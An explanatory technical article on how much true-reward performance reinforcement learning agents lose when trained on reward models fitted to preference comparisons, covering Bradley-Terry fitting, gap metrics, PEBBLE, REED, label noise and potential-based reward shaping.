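# Performance loss when reinforcement learning agents are trained on learned reward models

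## What is compared, and how is the gap measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward usually comes from a written rule, such as the score counter of a video game. For many tasks nobody can write such a rule, so researchers train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict the reward, often from people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. A program trained on these predictions usually earns less of the task's actual reward than one trained on that reward directly. To measure the gap, an experimenter needs a task with a known reward and two programs to compare, and must account for any other differences between them.

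### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is whatever it acts on. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. At each time step, the agent receives images of the screen, picks an action (a joystick move or a button press) and gets a reward equal to the change in the score. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of future rewards.

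Rewards far in the future usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return that the agent tries to maximise from time *t* until the game ends at time *T* is

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common choice in Atari work, a point that arrives 100 steps from now is worth 0.37 of a point today. Experimenters use discounting to train agents, but they usually evaluate a finished agent by adding up the rewards of one episode (one game, from start to end) without a discount. This sum is called the episode return.

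### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern for much of the later work. While the agent practises, the software cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declares the two impossible to compare, in which case the pair goes in the bin. The reward model assigns a number r̂ to every time step, and the sum of those numbers is the clip's total. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two totals into a probability that the person prefers clip 1:

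$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}}$$

The predicted probability that the first clip is preferred depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Suppose the model's rewards add up to 2.0 over the first clip and 0.5 over the second. The difference is 1.5, and e to the power 1.5 is about 4.48, so the probability is 4.48 / 5.48, or about 0.82. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other in the same way.

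Training then pushes these probabilities towards the labels that people gave. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\sum \left[\,\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\,\right]$$

where μ₁ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and ½ for a tie, and μ₂ is the remainder. In the example, a person who agrees with the model adds −log 0.82 = 0.20 to the loss. A person who picks the second clip adds 1.70, and the model's rewards shift to make that choice less surprising. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which pulls the 0.82 down to 0.79 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Without the cap, one careless click on an obvious pair could distort the fit badly.

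This recipe is still standard. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses it as the baseline for testing a version that ranks longer lists of clips. *Robometer* (2026), on reward models for robots, tests an alternative, a network that takes both videos as input together and predicts which one is preferred. It reports that this network ranked trajectories better than a Bradley-Terry fit (0.655 against 0.325 on its ranking measure), perhaps because Bradley-Terry scores each video separately.

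### The hidden-reward experiment

Learned rewards are most useful in tasks that have no true reward, but in those tasks nobody can measure how much performance an agent loses by training on a learned one. Christiano and colleagues therefore used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had true rewards.

1. Train one agent on the true reward, in the ordinary way.
2. Hide the true reward from a second agent and train it on the output of a reward model.
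3. Let both agents perform, and grade both on the true reward.

Hiding the reward takes some thought. Atari games print the score on the screen, so Christiano and colleagues painted that area black, and in the driving game Enduro they blacked out the speedometer as well. (The second agent came close to the first on the robot tasks and had a harder time on several of the games.)

The labels can come from people or from the true reward itself. With the true reward, the clip with the higher total is labeled as preferred. These synthetic labels are free and instant, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used them for most of their runs in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They point out that human labels add error because people mislabel clips and may want something other than what the score counts.

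The measured loss also depends on which agent is graded. In the 2017 design the reward model is online, meaning it keeps learning from new comparisons while the agent trains. Researchers can grade that agent, or freeze the finished reward model and grade a new agent trained on it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, did both in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When they gave the original agent more practice between rounds of labelling, its true return rose but that of the new agents fell. A reported loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which agent was graded.

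### Return gap, normalised return and regret

Write J(π) for the average episode return of a policy π, counted in true reward. The **return gap** is J(true-reward agent) − J(learned-reward agent). The **normalised return** is the second of these divided by the first. Ibarz and colleagues list average scores for agents of both kinds, all of which also learned from human demonstrations, and three of the games are enough to show the arithmetic:

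| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Return gap | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 225 | 0.27 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,000 | 0.33 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 | 1.73 |

The gap in Hero is about three hundred times the gap in Breakout, but only because Hero awards points by the thousand; as fractions, the two losses are similar. Raw gaps can therefore be compared within a game but not across games. The ratio can mislead when scores are negative, as they can be in Pong. If the learned-reward agent scored −5 and the other agent scored −10, the normalised return would be 0.5, which looks like a loss even though the learned-reward agent did better. Ibarz and colleagues also warn that their table does not compare the agents on equal terms, since the labels covered less than 1% of the learned-reward agent's experience while the other agent saw its reward at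 every step.

**Regret** is the highest true return that any policy could reach, minus J(π). Experimenters seldom know that maximum, but some tasks have a known upper bound. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a common set of simulated robot tasks, returns lie between 0 and 1,000 by design, as Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) note in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the true-reward agent scores 900 there and the learned-reward agent scores 850, their regrets are at most 100 and 150, respectively. The return gap of 50 equals the difference between their regrets, whatever the true maximum is.

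Two bad agents can therefore have a small gap between them. In Enduro, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used hardly ever overtakes another car by random exploration, so it struggles equally with the true reward and with synthetic labels. The gap is small even though the regret is large. Theorems mostly bound regret, whereas experiments mostly report gaps or ratios, and neither kind of result can be substituted for the other without knowing how good the true-reward agent was.

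"Normalised" also has several meanings in the literature, so scores normalised in different ways can't be compared directly. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, divides by the true-reward agent's return, as above. Ibarz and colleagues set a random policy at 0 and the best result from any of their set-ups at 1 when they pool their games. Atari papers generally set a random agent at 0 and an average human at 1, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021).

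### What can distort the comparison

**The scale of the learned reward.** Comparisons determine the order of clips much better than the size of rewards. Adding 5 to the learned reward at every step doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probability, because both clips have the same length. Doubling every reward raises the earlier probability of 0.82 to 0.95, but the same clip stays ahead. If the labels always favour the higher-scoring clip, larger rewards keep improving the fit, so the final scale depends on how long the experimenter trains the model and how tightly they constrain it. Ibarz and colleagues note that comparing a clip worth 10 with one worth 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100.

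Reinforcement learning algorithms are very sensitive to the size of the rewards they receive, so the arbitrary scale of a learned reward is a practical problem. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned reward to an average of zero and rescaled it to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also chose 0.05, by trial and error, and repeated the adjustment every 100,000 steps. *B-Pref* instead bounds the output with a smooth function (tanh). The learned return is therefore in different units from the game score, and the two numbers can't be meaningfully compared directly. A poor choice of scale can also lower an agent's performance even when its reward model ranks every clip correctly, and that loss would then be attributed to the reward model.

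In Atari work, the "true-reward" agent often trains on clipped rewards instead of the real game scores. Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1 during training, then graded the agents on the real scores. Point scales differ enormously between games, and clipping let them use one learning rate throughout. They acknowledged that the agent then cannot tell a large reward from a small one. Christiano and colleagues also clipped game rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Such an agent values a 10-point target and a 200-point target equally, so it will go for whichever it can hit more often. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as a radical change of objective, from the sum of rewards to their frequency.

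The choice can make or break the baseline. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents on 57 Atari games at once. One called IMPALA reached a median of about 60% of human performance with clipped rewards and close to 0% without clipping. The same agent with PopArt, a method that rescales the training targets automatically, reached 110% and 101%. Nor does the distortion always run the same way. Counting rewards regardless of size happens to suit the design of many Atari games, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) remarks, and there clipping strengthens the baseline and widens the return gap. In games where the rare large reward is what counts, clipping weakens the baseline and makes the learned reward look better than it is. Some later agents avoid the issue: *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) names Agent57 among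 several that compress large values instead of cutting them off. (Clipping the output of a reward model is a separate operation with its own effects.)

Many environments end the episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, and an agent can learn from that alone. If each step gives a small constant reward, the agent earns more reward by staying upright than by falling, so it learns to balance without any comparisons. Christiano and colleagues called this a subtle source of supervision and removed it. In their robot tasks, episodes continued after a fall, with a penalty in place of the ending. Their Atari agents received no signal when a life or a game ended.

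Removing game endings from training has a drawback. In Seaquest, a submarine must surface for air, but the agents of Ibarz and colleagues never learned to do so because the small penalty for the end of a game was less than the reward they gained from extra time shooting. They scored 500, against 12,400 for the agent trained on the true reward. Part of that difference probably comes from the missing endings and would remain even with a perfect reward model.

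Training the same agent from different random starting points (seeds) can give very different results, but Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs per task were the norm. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a 26-game benchmark and concluded that a trustworthy median score takes roughly 50 to 100 runs. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs and needs fewer runs to give a stable estimate. They also caution against comparing one agent's best score during training with another's final score, which on this benchmark produced differences larger than the real ones.

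Newer evidence supports this. Tanaka and Mahmood ran two widely used algorithms 100 times on each of 59 robot tasks. In about two thirds of the cases, the results departed detectably from a bell curve, and on one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs of the algorithm PPO failed. At that failure rate, if two identical agents are run three times each, their numbers of failed runs will differ about 65% of the time, and every extra failure lowers the three-run average by roughly a third of a successful run's reward. Christiano and colleagues' Atari curves average three runs and their robot curves average five, except that each curve with human labels comes from a single run.

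## How close do agents trained on a learned reward come?

In 2017, agents trained on a learned reward performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward in simulated robot tasks, but worse on several Atari games. Most later measurements used robot simulators, where newer methods need far fewer labels. The gap still varies widely between tasks, and on some tasks a modest share of wrong labels cancels most of the benefit of collecting more labels.

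### Eight robot tasks and seven Atari games

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each robot task and collected 700 comparisons per task from them. They also trained agents on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, and a baseline agent on the true reward. All the robot agents used the same learning algorithm, TRPO, which limits how much the policy can change in a single update.

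With 700 labels, the agents came close to the baseline's average performance on all eight tasks, although training was less stable and the results varied more. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than the baseline, perhaps because the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward.

These were fairly easy tasks for a reward model. The true reward in each was a simple formula (a second-degree polynomial) in quantities that the model received as inputs, such as positions and speeds. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a much simpler model would have been enough. They also removed the usual penalty for large torques, because a person watching a video can't see torque. That was sensible, but it eliminated one likely source of loss.

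The games were harder. The reward model had to work out what earns points from four consecutive screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Contractors supplied 5,500 labels per game while the agents practised for 50 million time steps. The clips in those comparisons contain at most 275,000 steps, or about half of one per cent of what the agent did. With synthetic labels, the results were:

| Game | Learned-reward agent compared with the true-reward agent |
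|---|---|
| Pong, BeamRider | Equal or close, with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never caught up |
| Enduro | Both struggled |

The agents that never caught up still learned a good deal. They often cleared the first level in Space Invaders, and they reached a score of 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

Christiano and colleagues are inconsistent about how many synthetic labels the Atari agents received. They list budgets of 350, 700 and 1,400, the same as for the robots, but then attribute the Pong and BeamRider results to 3,300 labels. The larger number is probably right, because they also say that human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones, and 3,300 is 40% fewer than the 5,500 human labels.

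### What human labels cost

The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 labels for a robot task took 35 minutes to an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Renting the computer for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that there was little point in reducing the number of labels much further, since labour and computing already cost about the same.

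Human labels were usually a little less effective than synthetic ones. On the robot tasks, they ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On Atari, 5,500 human labels were roughly equivalent to 3,300 synthetic ones, or 0.6 synthetic labels per human label. At 0.7 cents per human label, matching one synthetic label therefore costs about 1.2 cents. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: people make errors, different contractors disagree, and contractors work at uneven speeds, which concentrates the labels around a few stages of the agent's learning.

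Results on some tasks differed greatly from the average. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because one- or two-second clips of the game are hard to judge. In Enduro, human labels worked better than the true reward because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. Human labels also worked better than synthetic labels on Ant, a four-legged robot, where contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

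The later experiments below that measure a gap against the true reward all use synthetic labels, so they don't show whether these exchange rates still hold. The evidence on human labels therefore comes largely from the single-run curves from 2017.

### Reusing old experience

TRPO discards its experience after each policy update. This suits a reward model that keeps changing, but it slows learning, so training needs more labels. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past steps and learns from them many times. Because the stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes, the PEBBLE method recalculates the reward of every stored step after each update of that model.

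They also changed what happens before the first label. An untrained robot twitches at random, and a labeller who compares two clips of twitching conveys very little about the task. PEBBLE first has the agent explore on its own, using a temporary reward for novelty:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here *s* is the robot's current state and *s*⁽ᵏ⁾ is its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the states stored so far. The agent gets a higher reward for states far from those it has already visited, so it tries many kinds of movement. The labeller's first comparisons are then between clips that differ meaningfully.

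Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: making a two-legged walker walk, a cheetah run and a four-legged robot walk. With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs. They also rebuilt the 2017 method on PPO, a newer algorithm that also learns only from fresh experience. This version, Preference PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 1,400 or 2,100 labels. On all six tasks they tested from Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE matched the success rate of SAC trained on the true reward.

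On the four-legged robot, recalculating the stored rewards improved performance significantly, and the early exploration further improved both learning speed and final performance. For this robot, asking about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain also worked better than asking about random pairs, but it brought no extra gain on the walker and the cheetah.

Lee and colleagues also labelled some clips themselves, and one result shows a limit of using the return gap to measure performance. An agent trained on the walker's hand-written reward earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg. Another agent, trained with 200 labels from the researchers, learned to walk on both. Most people would prefer the second walker, but it could at best tie with the first on true return, because the first already had the top score.

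### What fifty labels can do

In most of these methods the reward model learns only from labelled clips. With 50 comparisons of 50-step clips, that is at most 5,000 steps out of the 500,000 that the walker takes during training. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2023), found a use for the rest. Their method, REED, adds a second exercise to the training of the reward model:

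1. One part of the network converts the robot's state and action into a list of numbers, called an encoding.
2. From that encoding, a small extra network predicts the encoding of the next state.
3. Training adjusts the network until its predictions agree with what happened next. This needs no labels, so every step the agent has ever taken can serve as an example.
4. A single final layer turns the encoding from the first step into a reward, and the labelled comparisons are used to fit it.

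REED is designed to give similar encodings to actions with similar consequences, so that a label on one also informs the reward of the others. Its distillation version trains the network to predict the encoding of the actual next state, while its contrastive version trains the network to pick the actual next state out of a batch of candidates. The distillation version can fail badly on robot-arm tasks, where successive observations look almost identical, because the network learns to give every state the same encoding, which makes prediction trivial but the encoding useless.

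Metcalf and colleagues advertise that, with 50 error-free synthetic labels, REED recovers 83% of true-reward performance on the four-legged robot and 66% on the walker. They compare this with 38% and 21% for existing methods, but those figures are for PEBBLE. SURF, a 2022 extension that trains the reward model on extra pairs it has labeled itself, did better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels, reaching 48% and 47%.

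The main results table lists the 83% under a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net, and gives contrastive REED only 31%. The full table in the appendix lists the 83% under contrastive REED, and the discussion matches the appendix, so two entries in the main table were probably swapped. The headline result also uses the better version of REED for each robot, although the other version was close on the walker (62%) and not far behind on the four-legged robot (65%).

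They also claim that REED does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. REED with 50 labels did better than PEBBLE with 500 on the four-legged robot (0.83 against 0.56) and somewhat worse on the walker (0.66 against 0.74) and the cheetah (0.70 against 0.86). Scores varied so much between the ten runs that the two shortfalls could be due to chance. It is fair to say that REED needs roughly a tenth as many labels, but these results don't establish that for each task.

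#### An average over the whole of training

Metcalf and colleagues compute the normalised return differently from a comparison of finished agents. They take the ratio of the two agents' performance at each point in training and average the ratios:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{true reward of the learned-reward agent at } t}{\text{true reward of the true-reward agent at } t}$$

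An agent that earned nothing for the first fifth of training and then matched the true-reward agent would score 0.8, even with no gap at the end. This helps explain why PEBBLE scores only 0.85 on the walker with 1,000 labels here, while Lee and colleagues saw it match SAC with 1,400. The measure can also exceed 1 if the learned-reward agent improves faster at first, because the true-reward agent's early performance is low and dividing by it gives a large ratio.

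Scores also depend on the baseline. With 50 correct labels, Preference PPO scored 0.51 on the walker, 0.50 on the cheetah and 0.68 on the four-legged robot, all well above PEBBLE. These scores don't show that Preference PPO is the better method, because they are probably relative to PPO trained on the true reward, which is a weaker baseline than SAC. Metcalf and colleagues left Preference PPO out of some later experiments because it performed poorly.

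#### Training a new agent on the finished model

All these scores come from agents that trained while their reward models were still learning. Metcalf and colleagues also froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. On the walker, the new agents usually did slightly worse than the original ones, which suggests that the models had fitted the original agent's experience too closely. On the four-legged robot, new agents trained on REED's models beat the originals with more than 200 labels. With PEBBLE's own models, the new agents did better or worse depending on the number of labels. These results are milder than those on HalfCheetah, where McKinney and colleagues saw new agents get worse as the original agent improved.

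### When a tenth of the labels are wrong

No human labeller is as reliable as an error-free synthetic label. The benchmark *B-Pref* therefore includes six simulated teachers, each a short program that compares two clips. One is always correct. The other five each depart from it in one way:

- Equal declares a tie when the two clips earn nearly the same reward.
- Skip refuses to judge a pair if neither clip shows enough of the wanted behaviour.
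- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning.
- Stoc chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- Mistake gives the wrong answer at random, on obvious pairs as well as close ones.

PEBBLE and Preference PPO both did fairly well with the correct teacher and with Equal and Skip. On the four-legged robot, Equal and Skip produced better agents than the correct teacher, which always picks a winner. Both methods often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. The usual remedy is to soften the labels, so that the model is never trained to predict an answer with complete certainty. Christiano and colleagues did something similar by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Softening the labels made only a marginal difference in the *B-Pref* experiments.

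Metcalf and colleagues used the same code with a Mistake teacher, which reverses 10% of the labels, and published the numbers. The reversed labels hurt performance much more on some tasks than on others. With 1,000 labels, PEBBLE dropped from 0.87 to 0.82 on the cheetah and from 0.85 to 0.76 on the walker. With 2,000 labels, it dropped from 0.94 to 0.55 on the four-legged robot.

More labels did little to make up for the errors on that robot. Going from 500 to 2,000 labels raised PEBBLE's score from 0.56 to 0.94 when all the labels were correct, but only from 0.48 to 0.55 when a tenth were wrong. With 50 labels, the errors made no visible difference (0.38 with correct labels and 0.40 with errors), presumably because the agent learned so little from 50 labels even when they were all correct. Someone who tests a method with only a few labels could easily conclude that it tolerates errors when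 it doesn't.

Metcalf and colleagues say that REED helps most when labels are wrong or scarce. Their results support the claim about scarce labels better than the claim about wrong ones. With 50 labels on the walker, contrastive REED improved on PEBBLE by 0.41 when every label was correct, but by only 0.22 when a tenth were wrong. With 2,000 labels on the four-legged robot, the improvement fell from 0.36 to 0.15. The walker with 500 labels is an exception, since REED helped slightly more there when some labels were wrong.

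### Feedback other than comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models on comparisons, which reveal only which of two clips is better, and others to predict each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. They attributed this to the widely varying size of the rewards, which makes exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, where they had clipped the rewards, the results differed considerably between games, and neither kind of feedback was consistently better. They also found, as Lee and colleagues did later, that the model learned more from a comparison of longer clips than from a comparison of single frames.

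Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a broader comparison on ten tasks: six simulated robots from the same family as the 2017 ones, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. They simulated six kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the simulated teacher provides |
|---|---|
| Rating | A mark from 1 to 10 for a clip |
| Comparison | The better of two clips |
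| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour, which the model learns to prefer to random behaviour |
| Correction | An improved version of a clip |
| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

Metz and colleagues trained each reward model on 10,000 clips or groups taken from expert agents at various stages of their training. They then used PPO to train new agents on the reward models. With error-free feedback, agents trained on some of the feedback types matched the expert on three of the ten tasks. On other tasks, including Ant and Swimmer (a snake-like robot), they did significantly worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best on Swimmer.

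The success of simulated descriptions is weak evidence of what people could provide. Each one contains an average of the true reward, so the model effectively receives 10,000 readings of the quantity it is supposed to infer. A person can say that leaning forward at speed is good but can't give its exact value, such as 3.2 points per step.

The results for Ant and Swimmer are surprising next to those from 2017. Both robots were among the eight on which Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the true reward, using 700 labels instead of 10,000. One important difference is that the 2017 labels arrived throughout training and covered whatever the agent was doing at the time, whereas Metz and colleagues fitted each model once, before the new agent started. (Christiano and colleagues also got poor results when they collected all their labels at the start.) The 2017 tasks also had no torque penalty.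 Metz and colleagues trained some of their experts with SAC but all of their learned-reward agents with PPO, so part of their gap may come from the algorithm.

### The gap by task and number of labels

Christiano et al. and Metz et al. show their scores mainly as graphs. The normalised returns below all come from Metcalf et al. They are averaged over all of training and are based on synthetic labels. The last column shows contrastive REED with correct labels.

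| Task | Labels | PEBBLE, all labels correct | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | PEBBLE with REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Walker-walk | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah-run | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
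| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| Quadruped-walk | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Button Press (robot arm) | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Button Press (robot arm) | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into (robot arm) | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into (robot arm) | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Standard deviations between runs are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so a difference of 0.05 in this table means very little.

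The task has the largest effect. In Sweep Into, where the arm has to push an object into a hole, PEBBLE reaches only about half of the true-reward agent's performance even with 20,000 correct labels. At the contractors' 2017 pace, a person would need about 20 hours to provide that many. The cheetah reaches 0.86 with 500 labels and gains almost nothing from 500 more. REED's advantage shrinks or disappears on the arm tasks once labels are plentiful, which fits its purpose of compensating for scarce labels.

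An agent's score also depends on what the reward model can observe. In the table, the reward model receives exact measurements, such as joint angles. When Metcalf and colleagues gave it small camera images instead, PEBBLE's score on the walker with 1,000 labels fell from 0.85 to 0.11, and on the cheetah it never rose above 0.03. REED recovered much of the loss on the walker (0.61) but little on the cheetah (0.16). PEBBLE can still score well with images if the task is simple enough. With images and 2,500 labels, it scored 0.93 at closing a drawer but 0.03 at Sweep Into.

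## When does a learned reward work as well or better?

Agents trained on a learned reward sometimes match or beat agents trained on the true reward, as Christiano and colleagues' robots did on average with 1,400 synthetic labels. One reason is that a learned reward can be easier to learn from. But an agent can also do well because the reward model's errors happen not to matter, or because it would have done well with almost any reward.

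### Rewarding progress

Many true rewards are sparse, meaning they are zero at almost every step. An agent that never happens to reach the goal has nothing to learn from. Engineers often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, and a reward model may have the same effect without anyone intending it.

Careless additions to a reward change the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

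Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. For a step from *s* to *s′*, add

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Any policy that is optimal with these additions is also optimal without them, and vice versa.

Klassen (2016) illustrates this in lecture slides with a bicycle on a row of four positions, with the goal just past the last one. Every move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. Future rewards are not discounted. One way to encourage progress toward the goal is to add 3 points for each move to the right, except the move into the goal. Another is to assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions, and 9 to the goal.

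| | Move right | Move left | One step back and forward again | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| 3 points per move right | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Potentials | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the plain bonus, the bicycle gains a point every time it backs up and returns, so it scores highest by never reaching the goal. With potentials, it loses the 3 points it gained by moving right each time it moves back left. Every route from the first position to the goal gains exactly 9 points, the difference between the potentials at the two ends, so the potentials don't change which route is best.

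The general proof works the same way. Let Q\*(*s*, *a*) be the highest return available after taking action *a* in state *s*. The added rewards cancel along the way, and only the starting potential is left:

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Since Φ(*s*) is the same for every action, the ranking of actions doesn't change. The same identity holds for the return of any policy, so every policy's regret also stays the same.

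Shaping changes how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates of Q. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the highest return available from it. With that potential, the best action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent would only need to look one step ahead.

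Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, can make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result by cataloguing the changes that leave various quantities derived from a reward unaffected. This helps to identify when ambiguity in the training data is harmless.

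The usual training of a reward model doesn't force its errors into the safe form, though comparing whole clips does leave room for shaping. Suppose a model gives credit for a point in a game ten steps before the point is scored. This changes the total only for clips that begin or end within those ten steps, so the model still fits most of the comparisons. The early credit is harmless and probably useful if those ten steps always lead to the point. But if the agent can collect the credit and then turn back, it can do so repeatedly without ever scoring, as in the bicycle example.

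### Early mistakes as a curriculum

A reward model that is too generous at first may also help. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a small grid world to follow instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The true reward was 1 if the scene matched the instruction and 0 otherwise. In their method, AGILE, the reward model estimates the probability that a scene matches, and the agent earns 1 whenever that probability exceeds one half. The model learns from correct scenes as positive examples and scenes the agent has produced as negative ones.

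Using the agent's scenes as negative examples causes trouble as the agent improves, because more and more of them are correct. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore threw out the 75% of these scenes that the reward model rated highest. When they threw out fewer, the agents learned faster at first but started to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

The AGILE agent learned more easily than an agent that used the same algorithm (A3C) with the true reward, and it reached a success rate of 99.5%. Its reward model was inaccurate at first, with a false positive rate of 20–50% (depending on how many scenes were discarded) and a false negative rate below 3% during the first 20 million steps. Bahdanau and colleagues hypothesize that these mistakes acted as a curriculum, since reward was easy to earn at first and became harder to earn as the model improved. This is plausible, and could be tested directly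 by adding similar false positives to the true reward and gradually removing them.

AGILE's advantage also disappeared against a stronger baseline. The true-reward agent's success rate rose to 99.9% when Bahdanau and colleagues added an extra training task, predicting from past scenes whether a reward was about to arrive. AGILE seems to have helped because plain A3C struggles with sparse rewards, a problem that other methods can also fix.

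### Judging each step of a long task

Newer evidence comes from language models that operate computers or play text-based games. Such an agent usually gets one reward, at the end, when a script checks whether it completed the task. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) added a reward model, itself a language model, that judges each step as good or bad three times. The average of the three judgments goes into the reward.

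An agent trained only on the step judgements of the improved reward model outperformed one trained only on the final outcomes. The paper shows this as learning curves and doesn't state the size of the difference. In a related experiment in the text game, reducing the weight of the step judgements to a quarter of the usual value lowered the agent's accuracy from 54.1% to 48.0%, while quadrupling it lowered accuracy only to 53.3%.

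The experiment suggests that step rewards needn't predict the outcome well to be useful. On the computer tasks, the fully trained reward model's judgments of individual steps matched a stronger model's 91.3% of the time, but it predicted the outcome correctly only 60.4% of the time. The experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn without outcomes, because the reward model had learned partly from them.

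### A perfect reward in a flawed simulator

Some agents learn a simulator of their environment and plan inside it. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) found that a reward function that is always correct in the real environment can fail badly in the simulator. The example is a simple game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and earns 10 for a hit or 20 for a bullseye. Its simulator predicts the next screen pixel by pixel, and the reward function that is correct in the real game checks the predicted screen for the image of an explosion at each target.

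If the simulator draws the explosion incorrectly, the perfect reward function doesn't detect an explosion and gives no reward, so the planner treats hitting a target as worthless. The function is still perfect, strictly speaking, because the garbled screen never occurs in the real game and the function can assign it any value.

The learned reward was a weighted sum over patterns of 3 by 3 pixels, and it carried over better to screens that were slightly wrong. In all three versions of the game Talvitie tested, planning with the learned reward earned more real points than planning with the perfect reward when the simulator made errors. Talvitie calls this coincidental, because the reward model had trained only on real screens and so had not learned how to handle flawed ones.

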